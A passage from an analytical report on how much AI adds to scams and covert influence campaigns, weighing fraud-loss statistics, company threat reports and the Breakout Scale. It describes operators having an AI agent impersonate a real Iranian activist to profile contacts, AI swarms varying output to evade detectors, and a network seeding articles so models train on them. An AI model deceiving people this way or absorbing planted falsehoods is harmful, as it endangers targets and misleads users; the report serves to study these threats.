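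The largest blind spot in these reports is open-weight models, because no provider can report on a gang that runs its own model. If medium-sized models are as cheap and as unlikely to refuse as Francis and colleagues found, the gangs with the most to gain from automation may be the least likely to appear in a threat report. Better safeguards at the big companies could make the reports even less complete by pushing fraud towards models that nobody monitors.

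The choice of striking cases exaggerates how advanced the typical scammer is, while missed cases hide how many scammers there are, so no simple correction will fix both biases. Counting published cases over time doesn't help either, because a company can publish more of them after hiring more investigators. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers two influence operations and no scams, but that doesn't show that fraud had declined.

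A single well-documented case can establish that something is possible. GTG-15001 proves that a model can keep thousands of false personas talking to real users at once. Companies could help show how common such operations are by publishing the six entries for a random sample of the accounts they ban for fraud, including the dull ones. Investigators could also start with people who have reported a loss to their bank. The bank has a record of how much they paid, and many of them still have the messages.

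## Reading fraud loss statistics

Published cases are too few and too unusual to show how much AI adds to fraud as a whole. Official loss figures cover far more victims, and the FBI's total has doubled since 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. But rising losses are evidence of execution uplift only if they include money gangs would not have taken without AI. That is hard to tell from victims' reports, because victims rarely know how the gang worked.

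### What the FBI's AI label measures

The FBI complaint center's report on 2025 was the first to give separate figures for AI. The overall total also covers crimes such as data breaches, so the table has a row for fraud alone, using figures from the FBI's announcement in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* (2026).

| FBI complaints, 2025 | Number | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
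|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 1,008,597 | $20.877 billion | $20,700 |
| Fraud | about 453,000 | $17.7 billion | $39,100 |
| AI-related | 22,364 | $893 million | $39,900 |
| AI-related, as a share of all | 2.2% | 4.3% | |

A complaint counts as AI-related only if the person who filed it mentioned AI, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. The count therefore misses victims who didn't notice the AI or didn't think it worth mentioning, such as someone who spent weeks chatting with a model that passed as human. Other victims may blame AI wrongly, just as listeners have mistaken more than a third of genuine recordings for fakes.

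Gallup's survey *United States of Scams* (2026) asked directly about particular features of each scam, and respondents thought 12% of cases involved AI or a deepfake. That is more than twice the AI-related share of the FBI's fraud complaints, which is about 5%. The survey also picked up many small scams that nobody reported to the FBI, so the two groups of victims differ, and neither figure measures how often scammers use AI.

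SecureWorld (2026), a cybersecurity news site, calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". It probably is a floor for losses in which scammers used AI, since AI use likely goes unnoticed more often than it is wrongly blamed. But it isn't a floor for losses that AI caused, because the total can include money that gangs would have stolen anyway, using AI only to save on wages.

The average AI-related complaint involves almost twice the loss of the average complaint, but much of the gap comes from the mix of crimes. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI-related losses, or 71%, compared with 41% of all losses, and it tends to cost victims a lot whether or not the scammer uses AI. The gap almost disappears when AI-related complaints are compared with fraud complaints alone. Comparing investment complaints that mention AI with those that don't would better test whether AI makes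 scams more lucrative, but this requires the number of each as well as the losses.

### Did growth speed up after chatbots arrived?

If AI added a lot to fraud, losses might have started growing faster once capable chatbots were widely available. The FBI's yearly totals allow a rough test. PropertyCasualty360's *Top 5 types of cybercrimes and how they've evolved* (2024) gives the totals for 2019 and 2023, and Veridify's *Cybercrime Losses 2019-2023* gives those for the years between.

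| Year | Losses | Growth | Complaints | Loss per complaint |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019 | $3.5 billion | | 467,361 | $7,500 |
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | 20% | | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% | about 840,000 | $8,200 |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% | 800,944 | $12,900 |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% | about 880,000 | $14,200 |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% | 859,532 | $19,300 |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% | 1,008,597 | $20,700 |

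ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so 2022 can serve as the last year before capable chatbots. Losses grew by an average of 43% a year from 2019 to 2022 and 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. If the break is moved to 2023, to allow gangs time to adopt the new tools, the averages are 37% before and 29% after. With the break at 2022, the average yearly increase in dollars rose from about $2.3 billion to $3.5 billion, but any total that grows by a steady percentage adds more dollars each year.

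The FBI's figures show no sign that AI sped up the growth of fraud, but they can't rule it out, because the years before ChatGPT were unusual. Complaints jumped during the pandemic, and according to KSL's *FBI says $10B lost to online fraud in 2022*, the FBI attributed that year's increase in losses to a near-tripling of reports of cryptocurrency investment fraud. Without AI, growth might have slowed much more after that surge.

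These numbers could hide a large effect from AI. Suppose losses would have grown by 17% a year after 2022 without AI, instead of 27%. They would have reached about $16.5 billion in 2025, so AI would be responsible for about $4.4 billion of that year's actual losses, or five times the AI-related losses in the FBI's report. Yearly growth has varied between 20% and 64%, so a ten-point difference wouldn't stand out.

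The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has a longer series of loss figures. Losses reported to it were $765 million in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Fraud and Scams*. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to Congress, puts the 2025 total at $15.9 billion from 3 million reports. The FTC's database includes complaints from the FBI's center, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice.

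The growth rates in the testimony imply that losses reported to the FTC rose by about 31% a year from 2015 to 2020, roughly tripled in the next two years, and then grew by about 21% a year to 2025. This series also slowed after chatbots arrived, but growth then picked up from a little over 10% in 2023 to 25% in 2024 and 27% in 2025. That is the best hint of an AI effect in either series, since gangs would take time to adopt the tools. However, it is only three data points, and the FTC says the long rise comes largely from a sharp increase in people who report losing $100,000 or more.

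If AI mainly lets gangs approach more people, as Anthropic's account of automation suggests, the first sign should be more victims with similar losses. From 2022 to 2024, however, complaints to the FBI rose by only 7%, while the loss per complaint rose by half. In 2025, about two-thirds of the growth in total losses came from additional complaints. This looks more like the effect of automation, but it could also mean that more victims decided to report.

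The average loss per complaint understates the average loss per victim when some complaints involve no loss. Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025) says the average victim lost $19,372 in 2024, but that figure is total losses divided by all complaints. Only about 256,000 complaints involved a loss, and the average among those was roughly $65,000. The average per complaint can also rise just because fewer people report failed attempts.

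### Losses that nobody reports

The United States has no official estimate of total scam losses. *Consumer Protection* (Bagdoyan, 2026), testimony from congressional auditors, explains that federal agencies don't share a definition of a scam and that the FBI's complaint form has no field for scams. The auditors had to ask the FBI for a special count for 2023, which came to about 589,000 scam complaints and $10.55 billion in losses.

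Gallup estimated losses from a survey instead of complaints. It asked 5,173 American adults about scams in 2025, then multiplied the share who had personally lost money (5.8%) by the adult population and by the victims' average loss ($4,371), which gave about $68 billion. That is more than four times the FTC's total, even though Gallup left out business losses and counted only the costliest scam in each household.

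The average loss is based on only about 300 people, and a few very large losses have a big effect on it (the median was $500). Gallup's 95% range for the total is therefore wide, from $33 billion to $114 billion. Even the bottom of that range is twice what people reported to the FTC, so the survey is strong evidence that most losses go unreported, but it gives only a rough estimate of the total.

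Because so much fraud goes unreported, a small change in reporting can look like a large change in fraud. Suppose Americans lost $68 billion in each of 2024 and 2025, but the share of losses they reported to the FTC rose from 18% to 23%. The agency's total would grow by about as much as it actually did. Nobody knows whether this happened, since Gallup's estimate covers a single year.

Other estimates scale up reported losses. The FTC calculates that fraud could have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) uses the FBI's 2025 figures to estimate losses of $148.2 billion, about 7.1 times the reported total.

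The federation's assumption about underreporting, which it describes as conservative, probably makes its total too high. People are more likely to report large losses. In Gallup's survey, 20% of scams that cost $2,000 or more reached the FTC or federal law enforcement, compared with 3% of those under $125. Using one multiplier for losses of every size therefore inflates the large ones, which make up most of the money.

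The multiplier also adds no information about trends or AI. The federation reports that losses rose 25.8% in 2025, the same growth as in the FBI's total. Its $6.3 billion estimate for AI-enabled fraud is likewise about 7.1 times the FBI's $893 million. That estimate would be accurate only if victims who noticed AI reported their losses at the same rate as other victims, and if every victim of AI had noticed it.

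Worldwide figures are scarcer. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that scammers received $17 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. The figure comes from the *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026), which the company's head of cyber threat intelligence gave to a US Senate committee. At the time of the testimony, Chainalysis had identified $14 billion and expected to find the rest later.

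Revisions like this can be large. Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the company's estimate of all illicit cryptocurrency payments in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion. Chainalysis's $17 billion scam figure is also hard to reconcile with the FBI's data. Complaints to the FBI in 2025 included $11.4 billion in losses that involved cryptocurrency, about two-thirds of Chainalysis's worldwide total. Some of the FBI's cases are not scams, but the most likely explanation is that Chainalysis misses many of the accounts scammers use. The $17 billion also excludes scams paid by bank transfer, card or gift card, so it is not an estimate of all fraud worldwide.

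Still, some of the American rise may reflect better reporting, or gangs turning to American victims, instead of a worldwide increase in fraud. Chainalysis says scammers received more than $12 billion in each of the past five years. By its count, their takings therefore grew by at most about 40% in the four years after 2021, while losses reported to the FBI tripled. Chainalysis has had longer to find the older payments, however, which makes growth look slower than it was.

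### Do scams that buy AI earn more?

Chainalysis also offers the most direct comparison of scams with and without AI. It looked for scam operations that had used cryptocurrency to pay Chinese-language vendors of face-swapping software, deepfakes and LLMs.

| Chainalysis's comparison | Paid an AI vendor | No visible payment | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average takings per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
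| Median takings per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Operations that paid an AI vendor seem to have made more money by receiving more payments rather than bigger ones. Their daily takings and daily transfers were higher than those of other operations by almost the same factor, so the typical payment was probably about the same size in both groups. Dividing takings by transfers gives $138 per transfer for operations that paid an AI vendor and $133 for the rest, though this calculation is crude because it divides a median by an average.

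More payments could mean more victims or more payments from each victim, since victims of investment scams often pay many times. Burns Koven takes the number of transfers as a sign that AI helps scammers manage more victims at once, and the higher takings as a sign that AI also makes the larger scams more persuasive. The first inference is plausible, but the second doesn't follow, because the number of transfers already accounts for nearly all of the difference in takings. Persuasion could still have contributed by getting more people to pay, but the data can't separate that effect from scammers contacting more people.

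A bigger problem is that successful gangs may buy more tools. Suppose 100 large operations take $6 million each and 900 small ones take $400,000 each. Half of the large ones and 5% of the small ones buy AI tools that do nothing for them. The buyers would still average about $3.3 million and the others about $710,000, which is almost exactly the gap that Chainalysis found.

The testimony contains good evidence that something like this is happening. Scams that bought phishing kits, ready-made sets of fake websites and messages, took 688 times as much money as regular scams. Those that bought social media accounts in bulk took 238 times as much. It is much more likely that small scams buy very little and large ones buy almost everything on sale than that a phishing kit multiplies a scammer's income by 688. If so, a ratio of 4.5 for AI is unremarkable.

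The way Chainalysis identifies AI users also affects the comparison. An operation that makes more payments is more likely to make one that the company can trace to an AI vendor, which would exaggerate the gap. But a gang that pays for ChatGPT by card or runs an open-weight model counts as not using AI, which would hide some of AI's effect. Chainalysis also groups face-swapping software with chatbots, though they help with different stages of a scam.

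Chainalysis sells tracing software to governments and companies, and in its testimony it recommends that the government use this kind of technology against scams. The company therefore has a reason to present scammers as sophisticated and traceable, though its figures may still be accurate. They are decent evidence that large scam operations buy AI tools, but they only weakly support the claim that these tools are why the operations are large.

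Chainalysis could improve on this comparison with data it probably already has. Blockchain payments are dated, so it could check whether an operation's takings rose after its first payment to an AI vendor. An operation might buy AI because it is already growing, so Chainalysis would need to compare that change with the change at similar operations that bought other tools at the same time.

### Data that would separate the causes

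AI spread at the same time as several other changes that could have raised fraud losses, so yearly totals can't show whether AI raised them, however many years they cover. Testing each explanation requires separate data.

**Cryptocurrency** makes large payments abroad easier to make and harder to reverse. Investment scams paid in cryptocurrency cost victims who complained to the FBI $7.2 billion in 2025, according to ASIS International (2026), an association of security professionals. But cryptocurrency can't explain all of the recent growth in losses. Losses that involved it rose by 22% in 2025, and the FBI's figures imply that all other losses rose by about 31%. Yearly figures for each type of scam, broken down by payment method, would show whether the scams that rely most on conversation grew fastest even when victims paid by bank transfer.

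**Scam compounds.** A gang can defraud more people without any AI by holding more workers captive. Yearly estimates of how many people work in the compounds would show whether takings per worker are rising. Chainalysis has found that since about 2022, payments to romance-baiting scams have dropped during the week-long Chinese New Year holiday, which suggests that much of the work still depends on people in East and Southeast Asia. If software took over the conversations, the drop should shrink over time, though it might not disappear, because the people who launder the money also take holidays.

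**Better reporting and better defences.** Repeating Gallup's survey every year with the same questions would show whether fraud is growing or victims are just reporting more of it. At its current size, the survey could track fairly well the share of adults who lose money, but it would need many more people to measure the amount lost precisely. Better defences can also hide an AI effect. In Australia, reported losses fell by 13.1% from 2022 to 2023, which the government credits to its new National Anti-Scam Centre. Scammers there had the same chatbots as scammers elsewhere, so the fall in losses doesn't prove that AI didn't help them.

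To measure AI's contribution, investigators would have to look at how scams worked, not just what victims noticed. They could take a random sample of complaints, collect the messages, and ask AI companies to search their records for the same text. This would miss gangs that run their own models, but it would replace the victim's guess with evidence in at least some cases. It would still measure only whether scammers used AI, not how much it helped them.

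Comparing fraud losses across languages can help estimate AI's uplift to scammers. Before chatbots, scammers could already write passable English, but few could hold a conversation in Finnish or Hungarian. If AI removed that barrier, losses from conversation-based scams should have grown faster in countries with less widely spoken languages than in English-speaking ones. Scams that need little conversation, such as fake online shops, can serve as a check, because a general rise in fraud or in reporting should affect them too.

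## Judging influence campaigns by the audience they reach

Fraud victims can report how much they lost, but an influence operation leaves behind posts, articles and accounts, and counting these can be very misleading. Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA), which ran fake American accounts around the 2016 US election, posted more than 9 million tweets between 2014 and 2017, and news outlets reported that up to 126 million Americans could have seen its content on Facebook. But Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, points out that more of the tweets were in Russian than in English. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, cite a study of the IRA's 2016 Twitter campaign in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

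SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that the only rigorous way to measure influence is to compare what people did with what they would have done anyway. An assessor needs the same baseline to measure uplift. This approach is right in principle, but investigators can rarely apply it because they usually find a campaign halfway through and don't know what its operators wanted. In May 2016 the IRA organised two opposing rallies outside an Islamic centre in Houston and encouraged one side to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters came, along with about 60 counter-protesters, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo at first thought the operation had succeeded, but later concluded that nobody could tell without knowing its aim.

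### The six categories

Nimmo's Breakout Scale rates an influence campaign by how far its message has spread from where the operators planted it, which investigators can assess while the campaign is still running. A "breakout" happens when people outside the operation carry the message to a new community.

| Category | What qualifies | Example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no breakout | A Polish campaign that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
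| Two | Breakout on one platform, or several platforms with no breakout | A pro-Chinese network whose hundreds of accounts got reactions only from each other |
| Three | Breakouts on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the press covered it |
| Four | Mainstream media pick up the message | A false story about Qatar's World Cup, planted by an Iranian operation, that Reuters briefly reported |
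| Five | A celebrity or politician repeats it | The musician Roger Waters calling a Syrian rescue group fake, as the Kremlin had |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The leak of hacked Democratic Party emails, after which the party's chair resigned |

A rating describes a campaign at one moment, so a campaign's rating can rise or fall. It also describes only potential impact, because a politician may repeat a false claim to an audience that rejects it.

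The categories rank how a campaign spreads rather than how many people it reaches. OpenAI rated one operation, which defended an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina, at the low end of Category Four because regional news sites published some of its articles, though its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions. It put Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, one category lower. The Houston rallies count as Category Six because of the call to bring guns, despite the tiny turnout. Nimmo defends that rating by arguing that anyone who had discovered the plan beforehand would have needed to act urgently. Rating campaigns this way is sensible for deciding which to investigate first, but an assessor can't treat a high category as proof of harm.

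### Nine campaigns that used Claude

Anthropic describes nine influence operations in its September 2026 report and rates eight of them on the scale.

| Campaign | Output | Claude's role | Distribution | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily scripts, posts and briefings | Writer, personnel manager | An existing radio station, Telegram, local news outlets | Four |
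| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles | Writer, rewriter | About 70 fake news sites, over 300 X accounts | Two |
| Turkish company targeting Malaysia | Voter targeting, false dossiers, fake news | Software engineer, rewriter | About 1,000 fake X accounts, one news site | Two |
| Russian state-media staff | Articles, captions, broadcast scripts | Sub-editor | Sputnik, RIA Novosti, RT | Not given |
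| Iranian state institutions | Plans, manuals, posts in six languages | Planner, writer | Iranian messaging apps, other social media | Three |
| Operator in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Writer, run by a script | Videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | Three |
| Exiled Iranian opposition group | Live chats, articles, fake spokespeople | Impersonator, profiler, writer | Telegram, Instagram, X, the group's own television and radio | Two |
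| Operator in Kenya | Tweets in batches of 50 | Rewriter | Fake accounts on X | One |
| Operation for officials of the United Arab Emirates | UN testimony, human-rights reports, dossiers | Writer, researcher | About 300 fake influencer accounts, a front charity | Three |

The number of items a campaign produces is a poor guide to its category. The French agency produced the most finished articles but is in Category Two. Anthropic found that most content in the nine cases drew little or no real engagement, and that the widest real audiences came from state media outlets.

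Some of the ratings look too high. Nimmo's Category Three requires real people to spread the message on several platforms. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in that category because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, but it found no evidence of a wider audience. It rated the Emirati operation Three because the activity ran across several platforms. Both sound more like Nimmo's Category Two, so the reason for a rating matters as well as the number.

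LKM Company, the French agency behind the false newsrooms, registered its web domains within ten weeks in mid-2025. Its software had Claude return each article in a fixed format, with set lengths and internal links meant to raise the sites in search rankings. The network sometimes rewrote the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other, which helped expose the coordination.

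The output averaged about 127 articles per site. More than 250 further X accounts commented on and shared the articles, but these accounts also belonged to the network. Claude greatly reduced the labour needed to fill 70 newspapers in about 20 languages, which would once have taken a large staff, but there is little sign that the network gained any influence. Anthropic says it stopped the network before it could build a real audience, so it is hard to know whether the search rankings would eventually have brought readers.

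A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to turn pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into material for the station Radio Lengo Songo. The research group All Eyes on Wagner found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had created and funded the station in 2017. The station therefore had an audience years before the operator began using Claude. To get material onto the national broadcaster, the operator also traded places on a Russian journalist training scheme for airtime.

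Much of Claude's work was managing staff. It drafted contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and wrote the criteria that the operators used to score employees' articles. It then recommended whom to keep and whom to dismiss. Claude refused a request to name real people as militants, which was meant to provoke the security forces into acting against them. The operator then switched to anonymous sources.

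This campaign reached more real people than the French one, but that doesn't mean AI contributed more to it. The station could have broadcast propaganda written by its staff, as it presumably had before. To estimate the uplift, an investigator would need to know whether Claude's scripts attracted more listeners or were more persuasive, and Anthropic has no figures on either. The local outlets that carried the material support the Category Four rating better than the station does, because a station that belongs to the operation is not a breakout.

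People linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, gave an AI agent about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and told it in Persian that it was now that person. The agent then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently didn't know the account was AI-assisted. The operators analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. They also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

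Anthropic rated the wider campaign Category Two because it circulated through the group's own outlets and accounts. That rating is nearly irrelevant to the impersonation, because people who discuss opposition politics with a friend in Iran may reveal things that could get them arrested. A few dozen such conversations could do serious damage without any public posts. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes the general point that the Breakout Scale suits campaigns that try to go viral but has limits for others. The impersonation is more like spear phishing, and an assessor should judge it by what the targets revealed.

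### What carried OpenAI's cases

OpenAI's cases from 2026 also suggest that AI-written text is rarely the reason a campaign gets noticed. In one batch of posts from the Rybar case, a tweet from an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers got 57.

The same report describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, soon to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The campaign evidently went ahead without its help, because about two weeks later the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on it. Other reports mentioned 300 operators in one province and Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, that they ran on their own computers.

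The extra models didn't bring the campaign much of an audience either. None of its YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views. In one update, the user said that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) got over 300 shares or comments.

The user's reports on harassment are more worrying, because a campaign to silence someone can succeed even if nobody else reads the posts. The reports described swamping Chinese dissidents with abuse and filing thousands of false complaints to get their accounts restricted. X had restricted the account of one target, Hui Bo, though OpenAI couldn't confirm that the complaints were the cause.

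Campaigns later in the year varied more in reach. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills and stayed in Category One. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign built around a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, that reached the low end of Category Three. The campaign used ChatGPT mainly for posts promoting the institute's website. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the site and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. A model adds less when operators can look scholarly by stealing real research.

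Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated a Russian operation in Latin America Category Five, higher than any other campaign it has disrupted. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, explains that they controlled a research centre whose local employees did original work in good faith, apparently unaware of the Russian connection. ChatGPT also helped the operators make fake leaked documents, but the centre's credibility seems to have come largely from people.

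### Why a campaign needs more people than a scam

A fraudster needs to deceive only a few of the people who receive a message. In the earlier invented example, a gang contacted 100,000 people, defrauded ten and made a profit. An influence campaign that changed ten minds among 100,000 people would hardly ever affect an election.

Suppose a million people vote and the winner leads by 10,000. To reverse the result, a campaign must get just over 5,000 voters to switch sides. In the eight-week trial of a covertly persuasive chatbot, the chatbot shifted a hypothetical vote by about one percentage point. If a campaign did as well with everyone it reached, it would have to reach about 500,000 people, half of all voters, and hold their attention for weeks. In a closer race it could reach fewer people, but operators seldom know in advance which race will be that close.

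Using AI to hold more conversations helps fraudsters more reliably than using it to write more articles helps propagandists. Each extra conversation has some chance of producing a payment, which the fraudsters keep even if every other target refuses to pay. A propagandist trying to change the result of an election gains nothing if the campaign shifts 1,000 votes too few.

Some influence operations, though, need to reach only a few people to achieve their aim. The Emirati operation wrote testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council and compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament. Anthropic couldn't confirm that any of this reached the small audience it was intended for.

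Commercial operators may not need to influence anyone except the client. The Turkish company's software had a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for a million views on the Malaysian prime minister's account. A client who pays for rising view counts might be satisfied even if no real people read the content. Staff in state operations have a similar reason to exaggerate their results to their superiors, so a growing market for AI-run campaigns is weak evidence that they work.

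### Reasons to expect larger effects

Low ratings may partly reflect early detection. AI companies can see a campaign while its operators are still writing the material, and a network banned in its first months has no time to build an audience. Some campaigns are also designed to stay inactive at first. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes a new wave of Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that copies the websites of real newspapers. The operation held three cloned news sites in reserve for 17 months before using them ahead of elections in the United States, Israel and France.

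But early detection can't explain every failure. Once Doppelgänger began posting in October 2026, more than 1,000 fake accounts produced an estimated 150,000 posts in three days. Alethea, a security company, found little authentic engagement with the posts it examined. By 10 October, X had removed about three-quarters of the 150,000 posts by suspending accounts. The Chinese unit's 50,000 posts also reached few readers.

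A more serious difficulty is that AI companies can't see much of what happens after publication. Anthropic says it loses direct visibility once a campaign is live. It could match one article by a Russian state-media worker to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views, but it doesn't know how much of the Russian outlets' work involved Claude. It also couldn't identify all the channels that showed the Bangladeshi videos. Finding no readers is good evidence that a campaign failed on a public platform with view counts, but weak evidence that it failed on radio or in private chats. Published cases are also a skewed sample, and the companies are assessing the misuse of their own products.

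Operators who run their own models are even harder to observe. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes leaked documents suggesting that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, told reporters that he had never seen such speed and scale. Speed and scale measure production and delivery, but they don't establish that anyone changed their mind.

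### The argument about AI swarms

Schroeder and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) argue that today's weak campaigns are a poor guide to future ones. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

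Swarms of AI agents would help with reaching an audience, the stage that has limited most campaigns. The agents would join existing communities, learn their slang and gain followers over months, rather than publish articles and hope for readers. They could test many versions of a message and spread the ones that worked. Varying their wording and posting times would also help them evade detectors that look for accounts behaving alike.

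Swarms persuade through apparent consensus rather than through a good argument in a chat. People judge what is normal partly by what others around them seem to think, so a crowd of apparently independent voices can make a rare opinion look common, and real users may then repeat it. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms could also drive journalists and politicians out of public life with tailored abuse, or spread doubt about courts and election officials. They present these harms as conditional and note that growing scepticism and a return to trusted news outlets could reduce them.

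Parts of this already exist. The studio behind the AI dating apps ran thousands of personas without supervision, and the fake activist's operators used a shared agent platform with long-term memory. But the dating apps supplied the users, and a human committee approved the Iranian group's content. No published case combines all five features with a large real audience. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines the risk in Mali and Ethiopia, likewise calls the full capabilities "emerging rather than entrenched".

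How much AI would help influence campaigns depends largely on why the Internet Research Agency (IRA) had so little effect. Schroeder and colleagues partly blame the cost and slowness of human labour, and AI would remove both. They add that the IRA may also have wanted to sow distrust, which a study of opinions and turnout could miss. But if most people pay little attention to strangers' political posts, AI agents would produce more posts for the same few readers. For accounts that broadcast to strangers, the evidence so far fits this inattention explanation better. There is very little evidence about agents that spend a year making friends, because nobody has published a good test of that.

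*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* proposes watching for persistence, coordination, adaptation, division of tasks and interaction between people and AI. These all describe the operation, so an assessor would also want a measure of its audience, such as how many established, independent accounts follow each persona and repeat its claims after six months. If that number rose steadily across a network, the low ratings of earlier campaigns would no longer be very reassuring.

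Chatbots offer another route to an audience. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that was probably AI-generated and falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video was linked to Russia, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its falsehoods. Someone who would ignore a stranger's post may trust the same claim in a chatbot's answer. Schroeder and colleagues describe a related tactic in which the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network publishes copies of articles across hundreds of sites with few human visitors, apparently so that AI models will be trained on them. Such a campaign can succeed with few readers, so investigators should measure its reach by asking popular chatbots about its claims and recording how often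 they repeat them.

### When money buys the audience

Political groups also used AI openly in the 2026 US midterms to make paid advertisements. A sponsor who buys airtime or a place in people's feeds doesn't need anyone to share the message. At an invented price of $20 per thousand views, reaching the 500,000 people in the election example once would cost $10,000. Reaching them every day for eight weeks would cost $560,000, which is plausible for a well-funded campaign but a lot for a lone operator.

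Cheaper production with AI may only save money for a rich campaign that could already afford actors and a film crew, but it might let a small campaign advertise for the first time. Either could also produce and test many more versions. Because these campaigns pay for their audience, the content has more influence on the result, so persuasion trials are more relevant here than they are to a fake newspaper that nobody reads.

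Open sponsorship gives viewers a reason to be sceptical and gives opponents someone to hold responsible. Fabricated footage can still deceive viewers, because they may know who paid for an advertisement without knowing that the candidate never said the words in it.

Covert operators can buy an audience too. The Iranian institutions paid to promote material on more than 100 channels, and the Chinese operators behind the data-centre posts discussed using Facebook advertisements. The Breakout Scale can miss this reach because paid views don't require anyone outside the operation to pass the message on. Investigators would need the platforms' records of who paid, how much they spent and how many real people saw the promoted material.

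## Estimating whether the harm could become catastrophic

No scam or influence campaign on record has done as much damage as the catastrophes AI companies plan for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If the economic threshold is read as $200 billion, text-native attacks could reach it through many small losses that add up, or through one deception that sets off a very large event.

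### Adding up small losses

The definition gives a total without specifying how many incidents may contribute to it, or over what period. A couple who lose their savings are harmed just as much whether other victims lost theirs in the same incident or in separate ones, so there is a good case for adding the losses together. Similarly, one of OpenAI's reasons for strict safeguards on hacking is that AI could increase the volume of existing attacks.

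The case against adding up losses is that the framework is mainly about harms that people feel immediately or cannot remedy. Fraud losses build up gradually, which gives banks and governments time to respond. Adding them up without a time limit would also turn almost any nuisance into a catastrophe, since an extra $5 billion a year comes to $200 billion after 40 years. A reasonable compromise is to count only the worldwide losses in a single year that would not have happened without AI.

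No one has measured that amount, but a rough range for the United States is possible.

| US fraud in one year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total losses | $33 billion | $68 billion | $196 billion |
| Share in which scammers use AI | 5% | 25% | 75% |
| Part of that share that would not have happened without AI | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| **Losses added by AI** | **$0.2 billion** | **$5.1 billion** | **$88 billion** |

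The first two totals are the low end and the centre of Gallup's estimate, and the third is the FTC's upper figure. The 5% is the AI-related share of fraud losses reported to the FBI. The middle share is about twice what Gallup's respondents thought, because many victims don't notice when AI is used. The high share assumes that most gangs now use a chatbot for something, as the insiders interviewed for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* did. The percentages in the third row are guesses.

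Even the high estimate is less than half of $200 billion, but it covers only the United States, which has about a quarter of the world economy. If fraud is as common elsewhere relative to income, the worldwide figures are about four times as large, or $20 billion for the middle estimate and $350 billion for the high one.

The high estimate is less likely than it may look, because all three inputs would have to be high at once. Suppose each input has a one in ten chance of exceeding its high figure, and the three errors are independent. Then there is a one in ten chance that AI adds more than roughly $27 billion in the United States, or $110 billion worldwide. But the errors may not be independent, because if AI helped scammers a great deal, there would also be more fraud.

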